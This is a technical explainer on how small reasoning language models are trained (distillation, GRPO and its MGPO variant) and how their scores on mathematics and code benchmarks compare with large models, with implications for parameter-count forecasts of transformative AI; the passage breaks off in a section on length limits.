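# Long reasoning in few-billion-parameter models: results on mathematics and code, and what they mean for parameter-count forecasts of transformative AI

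## What is a small reasoning model, and why does its size matter to forecasters?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size is usually measured by its parameter count, so a 3B model has three billion parameters. A reasoning model is a language model whose training leads it to write long intermediate work before it gives an answer.

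"Small" here means roughly one to eight billion parameters, the range used by Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*. The largest open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are about a hundred to a thousand times bigger. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare a 3B model from the Chinese company Weibo with DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion parameters), GLM-5 (744 billion) and Kimi K2.5 (one trillion). At two bytes per parameter, the 3B model takes up 6 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, while Kimi K2.5 takes up 2 terabytes. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the parameter counts of their flagship models, so exact size comparisons are possible only among open models.

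### What a token costs

To produce a token, a model multiplies tables of parameters by lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and each of these counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The standard rule is therefore that a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a 3B model uses about six billion FLOP for every token it reads or writes. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) bases its model of serving costs on this rule and adds a second constraint, the time a chip needs to read the parameters from memory.

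The rule leaves out attention, the part of the network that combines information from all earlier tokens. That cost grows with the length of the text. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) gives the cost of one token at position $L$ as

$$2N + 4\,n_{\text{layers}}\,n_{\text{heads}}\,d_{\text{head}}\,L,$$

where $N$ is the parameter count and the other three quantities describe the shape of the network. Take a 3B network with 36 layers and 16 attention heads of width 128. The second term then comes to about 295,000 FLOP for each earlier token. After 1,000 tokens attention adds 5% to the bill, and after 20,000 it costs as much as everything else together. For short answers the omission hardly matters. Reasoning models write long ones, though: Xu and colleagues gave VibeThinker-3B room for 64,000 tokens per attempt during training.

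Two FLOP per parameter also assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them to run for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, according to *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026). In these models, the total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, while the number of parameters active for each token determines how much arithmetic that token takes. Mixtral, an early open example, has 47 billion parameters in total and about 13 billion active, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

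The "A3B" in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B means that three billion parameters are active per token. *EvoRouter* (2026) uses this active count as its unit of cost. The model uses about as much compute per token as a dense 3B model, but it is not small in the sense meant here because all 35 billion parameters must be stored. Comparing models by total parameters can therefore overstate how much they differ in compute. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has about 130 times as many parameters as a dense 3B model but uses less than six times the FLOP per token, excluding attention.

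### Writing out the steps

Suppose the problem is 47 × 86. A model that answers immediately has to produce "4042" without writing any intermediate steps. With a chain of thought, the model writes 47 × 80 = 3760, then 47 × 6 = 282, then 3760 + 282 = 4042, before giving its answer. Each step is easy, and the partial results stay in the text, so the model can use them when it generates later tokens. The chain also takes more compute. If it takes 40 tokens and the bare answer takes 4, a 3B model uses about 240 billion FLOP instead of 24 billion. Reasoning models write much longer chains, with false starts, checks and second attempts.

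Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. Two common ways to increase it are to have the model write a longer chain of thought, or to have it make several independent attempts and then choose among the answers, for example by majority vote.

Small reasoning models learn to reason through two kinds of training. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes out solutions, and the small model (the student) learns to reproduce them token by token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem several times, an automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The check compares a mathematical answer with a known one, or runs code against test cases. Basic RLVR rewards only the result, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether or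 not the reasoning behind it was sound. VibeThinker-3B was trained with distillation first, then RLVR.

### The tests

Four tests recur in the results on small models, and all four have answers that a computer can mark.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a school competition run by the Mathematical Association of America. It is open to at least the top 2.5% of scorers on one qualifying exam and the top 5% on another. Students have three hours to answer 15 questions. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. The exam has two versions each year, AIME I and AIME II, and evaluators usually pool them. "AIME 2025" in a table of results therefore means the 30 problems from the two February 2025 exams, as *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, explains.

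HMMT, a tournament that students at Harvard and MIT run for high schools, is harder. Its February edition has three individual tests, in algebra, geometry and combinatorics, each with ten problems in 50 minutes. HMMT's *Testing Information* rates their difficulty between the middle of an AIME paper and a national olympiad. Answers can be fractions or expressions with roots, so the marking program has to recognise different ways of writing the same number. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) gives the score of the top 1% of human entrants in 2025 as 84.4% on AIME and 66.8% on HMMT.

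IMO-AnswerBench contains problems up to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 400 problems from past olympiads, 100 each in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and altered them so that a memorised solution would no longer fit. They renamed points, changed numbers, added irrelevant details and sometimes reformulated the whole problem. Every model they tested scored lower on the altered versions than on the originals. A language model grades the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders on 791 of 800 answers.

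A model that gets the right answer may still be unable to prove it. In the same work, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.2% of the short answers right but earned only 17.6% of the marks on an advanced set of problems that required full proofs. The proof problems are harder on average, so a lack of rigour may not explain the whole gap.

The usual test for code is *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), which collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and tags each with its contest date. A program counts as correct if it passes every hidden test, about 17 per problem on average. The dates let evaluators limit contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data, by using only problems newer than the model. This precaution matters, since one DeepSeek model did far worse on LeetCode problems from after August 2023 than on older ones. The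 collection leaves out the hardest contests (from AtCoder it takes only the beginner rounds), so a high score does not show that a model is among the best competitive programmers.

The label "LiveCodeBench v6" can mean either 131 problems from February to May 2025 or 454 problems from August 2024 to May 2025. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, their report on an earlier 1.5B model from Weibo, that scores are generally higher on the larger set and that published comparisons may mix the two.

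Mathematics contests mostly no longer distinguish between the strongest models. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) lists both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 100% on AIME 2026, and at 98% and 95% respectively on the February 2026 HMMT. On its own benchmark, which tests proofs in research-level theoretical computer science, they scored 18.1% and 4.5%. Two models that both score 95% on AIME can therefore perform very differently on harder mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) explains that MathArena, the platform behind many published AIME and HMMT scores, has replaced its competition tests with questions from new research papers.

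### How the scores are computed

A reasoning model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The standard score, pass@1, is the share of problems that a single attempt solves. Evaluators estimate it by making many attempts at each problem and averaging. The related score pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. Make $n$ attempts at a problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

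$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

then average over the problems. The fraction on the right is the chance that $k$ attempts, drawn at random from the $n$, all turn out to be failures.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case with 50 correct attempts out of 200. Pass@1 is 0.25, and pass@10 is about 0.95. The guide prints 0.94, which is the result of the simpler formula $1-(1-0.25)^{10}$, but Chen and colleagues show that this formula is biased. So a model that fails a problem three times in four will nearly always solve it at least once in ten tries.

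Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, which assumes that someone can tell which attempt is right. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters for Codex-S, a 12B code model. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 37.7% of their programming problems. With 100 attempts, it produced at least one correct program for 77.5%. When they had to submit one of the 100 without running the tests, and chose the program with the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

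Some published scores are labelled pass@1 but rest on many attempts. Xu and colleagues report a second set of VibeThinker-3B results, marked "CLR", for which the model writes 32 solutions to each problem, checks five key claims in each solution, and chooses an answer by weighted vote. The model never sees the answer key, so the score is a fair measure of the whole procedure, but the procedure takes more than 32 times as much compute as one ordinary attempt.

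Scores on small tests are noisy. On a 30-problem AIME, each problem is worth 3.3 points. Balunovic and colleagues run every model four times and estimate the variance of a score $p$ as $p(1-p)/N$, where $N$ is the total number of answers. For a model that scores 90%, four runs of AIME give 120 answers and a standard error of 2.7 points, or a 95% interval of about five points either way. The VibeThinker-3B evaluation averages 64 runs on contests such as AIME and HMMT, 16 on IMO-AnswerBench and 8 on code. By the same formula, 64 runs of AIME reduce that standard error to 0.7 points.

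That figure is too favorable for judging how good the model is at problems of this kind. Sixty-four runs give a precise estimate of its performance on these 30 problems, but not of how it would have done on another 30. A gap of two or three points between two models on one year's AIME is therefore weak evidence that the higher-scoring one is better.

### Why forecasters care about the parameter count

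In 2020 Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, from biological quantities. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarises her method as treating the computation needed for training as the bottleneck and estimating it from several hypotheses, or "biological anchors". One of them, the genome anchor, sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. A 3B model has about four times as many. Cotra gave the genome anchor a weight of only 10%, and put 65% on three hypotheses that scale the parameter count to the brain's processing power and arrive at far larger networks. If models with a few billion parameters can do reasoning that until recently took hundreds of billions, a count near one billion becomes harder to dismiss. But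 the genome anchor also assumes as much computation per second as a human brain performs, so small models' success on contests bears directly only on its assumption about parameter count.

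## How well do models of a few billion parameters do on competition mathematics and code?

In mid-2025, Hugging Face's 3B model SmolLM3 scored 36.7% on AIME 2025, and the best models of one to two billion parameters did about as well, according to figures in Xu and colleagues' report on VibeThinker-1.5B. About eleven months later, Weibo's VibeThinker-3B scored 91.4% on the same 30 problems. Large models had reached such scores first. The questions for a parameter-count forecast are how long small models took to match those scores and whether they also match large models outside one short exam.

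### The record from July 2025 to November 2026

Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, released in July 2025, outscores DeepSeek R1, a 671B reasoning model released that January, on two mathematics competitions. It scores 81.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.0% for R1, and 55.5% on HMMT 2025, compared with 41.7%.

VibeThinker-1.5B, released in November 2025, has less than half as many parameters as the Qwen model. It also beat R1 on both AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, scoring 74.4% and 50.4%. The model it started from, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had scored 4.3% and 0.6%. VibeThinker's code results were weaker. It scored 55.9% on the earlier LiveCodeBench v5, against R1's 65.9%. Xu and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the starting model having been trained on little code. On the 131-problem version of LiveCodeBench v6, VibeThinker scored 51.1%.

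The next small Qwen model, Qwen3.5-4B, belongs to a family that Alibaba introduced in February 2026. It scored 18 points higher than its predecessor on HMMT 2025 (73.8%) and 7 points higher on LiveCodeBench v6 (62.0%), but slightly lower on AIME 2025 (79.8%) and IMO-AnswerBench (48.7%). It scored 84.0% on AIME 2026.

VibeThinker-3B, from June 2026, made a much larger jump. Xu and colleagues report 94.3% on AIME 2026, 89.3% on HMMT 2025, 76.4% on IMO-AnswerBench and 80.2% on LiveCodeBench v6. In their comparison with ten other open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, it scores highest on every mathematics and coding test. The runner-up on AIME 2026, a 14B model from Mistral, scored 85.0%. With claim-level reliability assessment, the 32-attempt voting procedure, VibeThinker-3B's AIME 2026 score rises to 97.1%. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength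 of Post-Training*, advises keeping that figure separate from the ordinary pass@1 score.

In October 2026 a 1B model matched larger models on AIME. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.01% on AIME 2026 and 74.25% on BeyondAIME, a set of harder problems in the same format. The earlier 950-million-parameter model in *MobileLLM-R1* scored 15.5 on AIME. The company Paradigma trained Limite from scratch, whereas both VibeThinkers started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. This difference matters because *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of a method for training reasoning models, warns that some results on small models hold only for the Qwen family.

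The newest of these models is TwIL-8B, which the company webAI released in November 2026. At 8.8 billion parameters, it is slightly over the usual limit for a "small" model. Le Fil IA's *webAI lance TwIL-8B, un modèle de raisonnement de 8,8 milliards de paramètres* (2026) reports scores of 88.3% on AIME 2025 and 81.6% on LiveCodeBench, though webAI did not record which version of LiveCodeBench it used. TwIL-8B generates about 19,500 tokens per AIME 2026 problem. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B generates about 31,200 and scores 4.2 points higher, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 generates only about 5,000.

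TwIL-8B did not advance the record for small models, since it scores lower on AIME 2025 than VibeThinker-3B with almost three times as many parameters. But it does show that high scores are no longer limited to one or two specialist laboratories, as does IBM's general-purpose Granite 4.2 8B, the model webAI built it on. Granite 4.2 8B scores 86.67% on AIME 2025, according to *granite 4.2 8b*, the model's page on the hosting company Replicate's site. The 3B Granite scores 78.33%.

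### The lag behind larger systems

The table lists each small model beside a larger system with a similar or slightly lower score and gives the number of months between the two releases.

| Small model | Test | Score (%) | Larger system | Its score (%) | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 (July 2025) | AIME 2025 | 81.3 | DeepSeek R1, 671B (January 2025) | 70.0 | 6 |
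| VibeThinker-1.5B (November 2025) | AIME 2025 | 74.4 | DeepSeek R1, 671B (January 2025) | 70.0 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (February 2026) | LiveCodeBench v6 | 62.0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, size unpublished (June 2025) | 61.2 | 8 |
| VibeThinker-3B (June 2026) | AIME 2026 | 94.3 | DeepSeek V3.2, 671B (December 2025) | 94.2 | 6 |
| VibeThinker-3B (June 2026) | HMMT 2025 | 89.3 | GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025) | 90.0 | 10 |
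| VibeThinker-3B (June 2026) | IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | GPT-5, size unpublished (August 2025) | 76.0 | 10 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B (June 2026) | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | 86.1 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B (April 2025) | 82.4 | 14 |
| Limite 1B (October 2026) | AIME 2026 | 94.0 | DeepSeek V3.2, 671B (December 2025) | 94.2 | 10 |
| TwIL-8B (November 2026) | AIME 2025 | 88.3 | OpenAI o3, size unpublished (April 2025) | 88.9 | 19 |

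The six-month lag between VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek V3.2 understates how far VibeThinker-3B is behind the frontier. V3.2 was a strong open model in December 2025, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro was already out. In figures collected by Xu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro scores 97.5% on HMMT 2025 and 83.1% on IMO-AnswerBench, 8 and 7 points ahead of VibeThinker-3B.

VibeThinker-3B's scores are closest overall to those of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The two are within three points of each other on all seven mathematics and coding tests, with VibeThinker-3B ahead on three and behind on four. Compared with GPT-5, the flagship model OpenAI released the same month, VibeThinker-3B is slightly ahead on HMMT 2025 and IMO-AnswerBench, and three to four points behind on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench v6. So in June 2026 the best small model was roughly ten months behind the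 frontier in contest mathematics.

The lag looks longer in code. OJBench is another collection of contest programming problems, and every model scores lower on it than on LiveCodeBench. VibeThinker-3B solves 38.6% of the OJBench problems, almost exactly as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025), while Gemini 3 Pro solves 58.8%. On LiveCodeBench v6, VibeThinker-3B scores 80.2%. Microsoft AI (2026) reports 87.7% for MAI-Thinking-1, a trillion-parameter model released in the same month.

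These lags are rough because, as Raschka points out, Weibo tested VibeThinker-3B itself but took its rivals' scores from their developers' reports and from public leaderboards. Laboratories differ in how many tokens they allow, how they sample and how they mark answers, so a difference of a point or two may come from the test setup. No outside group seems to have published a comparison of all the models under the same settings that includes VibeThinker-3B or Limite 1B.

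There is also reason to expect some lag however good small models become. Weibo trained VibeThinker-3B partly on solutions written by stronger models, which had to exist first. The lag therefore partly measures how quickly developers can transfer an ability from a large model to a small one, and it doesn't show how long the small model would have needed without those solutions.

### What 30 problems can and cannot measure

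Chance alone often moves a model's score on a single AIME run by more than 3.3 points, the value of one problem. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, including AIME 2024. They changed only the random seed, which determines a model's random choices. The standard deviation of a single run was between 5 and 15 points. The binomial formula gives noise of about this size, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points on one run of 30 problems for a model that solves 30% of such problems. A three-point improvement in a single run is therefore usually noise, as *One Symptom, Three Levers* concludes.

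Repeating the exam 64 times, as Weibo did, removes nearly all of this error, but the score still depends on which 30 problems the examiners chose.

To separate the two, suppose that a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$. Treat an exam as $n$ problems drawn at random from all those that the examiners might have set, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of $p_i$ across that larger pool. If the model makes $k$ attempts at each problem, the variance of its average score is

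$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{nk}.$$

The first term comes from chance in which problems are on the exam. It does not depend on $k$, so only an exam with more problems reduces it. The second term comes from chance in individual attempts and shrinks as $k$ grows.

Suppose VibeThinker-3B's 94.3% on AIME 2026 came from always solving 27 of the 30 problems and solving each of the other three 43% of the time. Random variation between attempts would then give a single run a standard error of 2.9 points, which averaging over 64 runs would reduce to 0.4. The selection of problems would contribute a standard error of 3.1 points regardless of the number of runs. A 95% interval for the model's accuracy on AIME problems in general would extend about six points either way, from roughly 88% up to the 100% ceiling.

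The figure depends on how the model's failures are spread across problems. If it solved every problem 94.3% of the time, the choice of problems would not matter. If it always solved some problems and never solved others, the choice would contribute 4.2 points. Reasoning models are usually closer to the second case, since they almost always solve many of the problems on a typical exam and mostly fail a few.

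Comparisons between two models on the same exam are somewhat more reliable. An unusually hard exam lowers both scores, so part of the error cancels. How much cancels depends on whether the two models fail the same problems, which published averages do not show.

Errors of this size are too large to rank VibeThinker-3B (94.3%), DeepSeek V3.2 (94.2%) and Limite 1B (94.0%) on AIME 2026, where their scores differ by less than a tenth of one problem. TwIL-8B, which webAI made by training Granite further, scores 1.6 points higher than Granite on AIME 2025. That is half a problem, too small a difference to show that the additional training made Granite better at mathematics.

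Averaging over four contests (the two AIMEs, HMMT 2025 and the 2025 Brown University Math Olympiad) quadruples the number of problems, which halves the error from which problems were chosen. On this average, VibeThinker-3B scores 92.2%, GPT-OSS-120B 92.1%, DeepSeek V3.2 93.6% and Kimi K2.5 95.8%. VibeThinker-3B is still tied with GPT-OSS-120B, but Kimi K2.5 begins to show a lead.

IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems, so its scores are more precise still. A score of 76.4% has a standard error of at most 2.1 points. GLM-5 leads VibeThinker-3B by only 1.5 points on AIME 2026, but by 6.1 points, or about 24 problems, on IMO-AnswerBench. That is roughly twice the standard error of the difference, even before accounting for both models having answered the same questions. GLM-5's lead there is therefore probably real, and VibeThinker-3B has come close to the best open models of early 2026 but has not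 quite matched them.

### Problems that are hard to memorise

A model can also score well because it has seen the answers. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory but fail on tests published after their training ended. Weibo removed training examples that shared ten-word sequences with the tests. However, AIME 2026 took place in February, months before VibeThinker-3B and Limite 1B came out, so its date alone cannot rule out that they were trained on its problems.

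Weibo's test on new programming contests leaves much less room for this. Xu and colleagues used eight LeetCode contests of four problems each, held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, and dated their report 15 June. VibeThinker-3B wrote four independent Python programs for each problem, with no chance to revise them, and each program had to pass every hidden test to count. Of its 128 programs, 123 passed (96.1%), compared with 128 for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, 122 for GPT-5.2, 111 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 98 for GLM-5.

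The 128 submissions cover only 32 different problems, so this test has the same weakness as an AIME. Four of VibeThinker-3B's five failures came in a single contest, where it passed 12 times out of 16. Seven of the other 13 models also scored exactly 12 there, as would happen if they all failed the same problem on all four attempts. The one-submission difference between VibeThinker-3B and GPT-5.2 therefore doesn't show which model is better. VibeThinker-3B's high overall pass rate is still evidence that it didn't rely on stored solutions, because a model that did should have done badly on problems that were a few weeks old.

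I would not read the order of the table as a ranking of programmers, though.

GLM-5 scores higher than VibeThinker-3B on LiveCodeBench v6 and OJBench but 20 points lower on LeetCode, so that result depends heavily on the kind of problem and on how each model was set up.

Formal proofs offer a different kind of protection because a program checks every step. Models can write these proofs as code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (June 2026) introduced a 4B model that writes Lean proofs and tested it on MiniF2F, whose test set has 244 formal statements from school competitions, including the AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad. An attempt counts only if Lean accepts it with no gaps and it contains the original statement word for word, so the model can't get credit for proving something easier.

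With 32 attempts per problem, Pythagoras-Prover-4B proved 86.1% of the statements and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which has 671 billion parameters, proved 82.4%, a difference of nine problems. Lean can identify the correct attempt, so the pass@32 score is the success rate a user would get with 32 attempts.

A model can't pass a Lean test by guessing the final answer, but it could pass by reproducing a memorised proof. MiniF2F dates from 2022, so models may have seen its proofs in training. Leang and colleagues therefore built a second test of 488 altered statements, and every model did worse on it. Pythagoras-Prover-4B fell by 2.9 points to 83.2%, and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, an earlier open prover eight times its size, fell by 4.5 points to 83.6%. Leang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours the Pythagoras models, whose training data included statements altered in the same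 way.

Size still helps within each family of provers. DeepSeek's 7B prover scores 75.6% on MiniF2F, against 82.4% for the 671B version, and Pythagoras scores 86.1% at 4B and 89.8% at 32B. The 4B Pythagoras model beats the 671B DeepSeek model because its training method is newer, and larger models can use that method too.

Systems also differ more on harder theorems. PutnamBench contains 672 problems from the Putnam, a competition for university students. The 32B Pythagoras model solves 93 of them with up to 2,048 attempts per problem, the best open result in the comparison. Seed-Prover, a closed system from ByteDance, solves 331 using an unknown amount of computation.

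### What a near-perfect AIME score no longer distinguishes

By late 2026, AIME scores had almost stopped tracking general ability among strong models. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists 19 models from five laboratories, with their scores on the same 30 AIME problems and their ratings on the ECI, Epoch AI's index of general capability. Seventeen solve between 26 and 29 problems. The nine models with the highest ECI ratings solve 26.6 on average, and the other ten solve 28.2. Kimi K3, the highest rated of the 19, solves 28, and Qwen3.7-Plus, the lowest rated, solves 29.

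HMMT can still separate some models that score the same on AIME. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares three base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. With 32 attempts per problem, two solve 96.7% of AIME 2026, or all but one problem, and the third solves 90.0%. On the February 2026 HMMT, the same three models solve 96.9%, 87.9% and 66.7%.

The best systems, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, score close to the maximum on HMMT as well. The strongest systems of late 2026 work on open research problems, and a score of 94% on AIME gives almost no information about whether a model could contribute to one. The published contest scores of VibeThinker-3B and Limite 1B therefore don't show whether they are far behind on such work or surprisingly close.

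For programming, there is some evidence beyond contests, and it is less favourable to small models. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model must make changes to real software projects, which requires navigating a large existing codebase and using tools over many steps. IBM's Granite 4.2 8B completes 19.1% of these tasks and the 30B version 33.3%, according to Replicate, while Microsoft AI reports 52.8% for MAI-Thinking-1. On AIME 2025, by contrast, the 8B model is only ten points behind Microsoft's. VibeThinker-3B has no comparable score, and Raschka notes that its developers did not train it to use tools or to program as an agent.

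## How is a small model trained to reason at length?

Weibo built VibeThinker-3B from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an Alibaba model for programming. Weibo kept the standard Qwen architecture, which Raschka calls the least surprising part of the project. It changed the model only through post-training, the training done after a model has learned to predict ordinary text.

In post-training, the model first imitates long solutions by stronger models, then practises on problems with checkable answers, then imitates the best of its own solutions, and finally practises following instructions. Xu and colleagues describe each step but, as Raschka points out, they did not run controlled tests of every step, so it is unknown how much each one contributed to the final score. Outsiders cannot easily find out either. WeiboAI says on the model's Hugging Face page that its data came from public sources, but that it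 has no fixed timeline for releasing the data recipes or the reinforcement learning code.

### Imitating long solutions

Weibo began with mathematics problems that had reliable final answers and programming tasks that had working tests. It then rewrote them into new problems by combining concepts or changing the constraints. The new problems had no answer key, so teacher models solved each one several times and Weibo took the most common answer as correct.

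The teacher models, which Xu and colleagues do not name, also wrote several full solutions to each problem. Weibo discarded solutions with wrong answers, failing code or plainly invalid steps, and kept several of the rest for each problem. Reinforcement learning later strengthens approaches the model already produces, so training on several methods is meant to give it more approaches to strengthen.

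The small model learns from these solutions by supervised fine-tuning. For a problem $x$ and a teacher's solution $y$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the teacher's next token after reading everything before it. A 20,000-token solution therefore supplies 20,000 small corrections.

Weibo did this in two rounds. The first made five passes over the whole collection, which also included science questions, ordinary conversation and instruction following. The second made two more passes over a much narrower set. To build that set, Weibo dropped every solution shorter than 5,000 tokens, had the older VibeThinker-1.5B, a model half the size, attempt each remaining problem eight times, and kept only the problems it failed at least six times.

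Weibo also had an unusual way of selecting checkpoints, the copies of the model saved throughout fine-tuning. It tested them separately in each domain and picked the one with the highest pass@k, even if another had a better pass@1. It then merged these specialists into one model. For VibeThinker-1.5B, Xu and colleagues used four mathematical specialists, in algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, and set each parameter of the merged model to the mean of the four corresponding parameters. They report that the merged model did well on both pass@k and pass@1.

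### Learning from its own attempts

The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Weibo uses a variant of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek R1 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*).

GRPO has the model make $G$ attempts at the same problem. Attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then gives the attempt an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

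$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and three are correct. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The advantages add up to zero, apart from rounding. Training makes the tokens of the three correct attempts more likely and those of the five wrong attempts less likely.

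For each token of an attempt with advantage $A$, training tries to increase

$$\min\{\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability the current model gives the token, divided by the probability the model gave it when it wrote the attempt, and the clip function holds this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. GRPO averages the result over the tokens of each attempt, then over the whole group. The clip prevents one batch of attempts from changing the model too much. Once a token from a correct attempt has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

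GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains a mistake that the model later repairs, GRPO reinforces the mistake along with the repair. The older algorithm PPO is designed to avoid this by training a second network to estimate, at each point in a solution, how likely the solution is to succeed. Guo and colleagues write in their supplement that they preferred GRPO because this second network is usually about as large as the model itself, and because its task is especially hard for long reasoning, where the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

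A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this advantage collapse in *R3*. Working with a 1.5B model, they store old attempts and add a few with the opposite result to any group that is all correct or all incorrect. Weibo uses a simpler remedy, removing before each stage the problems that the model always solves or always fails.

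On hard problems, most groups from an untrained small model would be all wrong. The base model of VibeThinker-1.5B solved 4.3% of AIME 2025. If it had a 4.3% chance on every problem, all eight attempts would fail $0.957^8$ = 70% of the time. The true share of all-wrong groups would be higher, because a model's rare successes tend to be on a few easy problems. Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions avoids this difficulty, because a model can imitate the solution to a problem it has never solved. This is a strong practical reason to put distillation first.

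### Favouring problems solved about half the time

Weibo's variant, MaxEnt-Guided Policy Optimization (MGPO), multiplies each advantage by a weight that depends on the share $p$ of attempts in the group that were correct:

$$w(p) = e^{-\gamma D(p)}, \qquad D(p) = p\ln\frac{p}{0.5} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.5}.$$

$D(p)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the model solves the problem half the time and grows toward $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The constant $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weight falls, and with $\gamma = 0$, MGPO is the same as GRPO.

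Xu and colleagues do not give the $\gamma$ they used, so the table shows the weights for two possible values.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Weight, γ = 1 | Weight, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
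| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.73 | 0.21 |

With $\gamma = 1$, the weight only slightly lowers the correct attempts' advantage in the worked example, from 1.29 to 1.25. A lone success out of eight still has a larger advantage, 1.93. With $\gamma = 5$, the lone success has the smaller advantage, 0.54 compared with 1.10. So $\gamma$ determines whether the model learns most from its rarest successes or from problems it already solves fairly often.

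GRPO already gives the most weight to problems that the model solves in about half its attempts. The absolute values of the eight advantages sum to 5.3 when one attempt is correct, 7.7 when three are, and 8 when four are. MGPO strengthens this tendency, but how much it helps is unknown because Xu and colleagues do not report training VibeThinker-3B with ordinary GRPO instead.

### Room for 64,000 tokens

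Reinforcement learning needs a limit on the length of each attempt. If the model reaches the limit before it answers, the attempt fails, even if the reasoning was going well. A tight limit therefore trains the model to be brief and saves computation.

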